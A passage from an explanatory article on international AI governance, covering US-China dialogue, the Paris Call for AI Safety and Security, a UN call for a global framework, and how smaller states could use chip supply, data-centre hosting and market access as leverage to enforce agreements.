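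So far the two countries have promised in writing to talk and to warn each other, but neither has promised to slow its AI development. The talks could still help them prepare for a slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to get verification measures ready. If an accident later persuaded both leaders to slow down, they would need less time to work out how.

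Smaller groups have promised somewhat more. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

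Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. No country has to act on the request.

### What smaller states could do

Countries that build no frontier AI still have some power over those that do, particularly through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could help enforce an agreement by refusing to supply whichever side broke it. An embargo would work slowly because the violator would keep the chips it already had. If its stock would otherwise have doubled in a year, a one-year embargo would leave it with half as much computing power as it expected. Because all three countries rely on the United States for their defence, China knows they are much more likely to cut off its supply than America's.

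Countries that host data centres could inspect them or turn customers away. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equivalent to about a million H100s, so host countries could supervise a large part of China's capacity without Beijing's permission. American companies also build abroad, and host countries could apply the same rules to them.

Small states can also use access to their markets as leverage, especially if they act together. Assuming a 10% return, as before, a country that provides 2% of a company's business could demand a delay of about two and a half months before the company would do better to leave that market. Ten such countries together could demand more than two years. This would work only if the company believed that all ten would hold firm, but each would be tempted to let it back in for the sake of jobs or better software.

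IFP also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification methods together. Joint development would cost far less than an embargo. Inspectors from a country with no frontier developer might also be more acceptable in both Beijing and San Francisco than inspectors from a rival.
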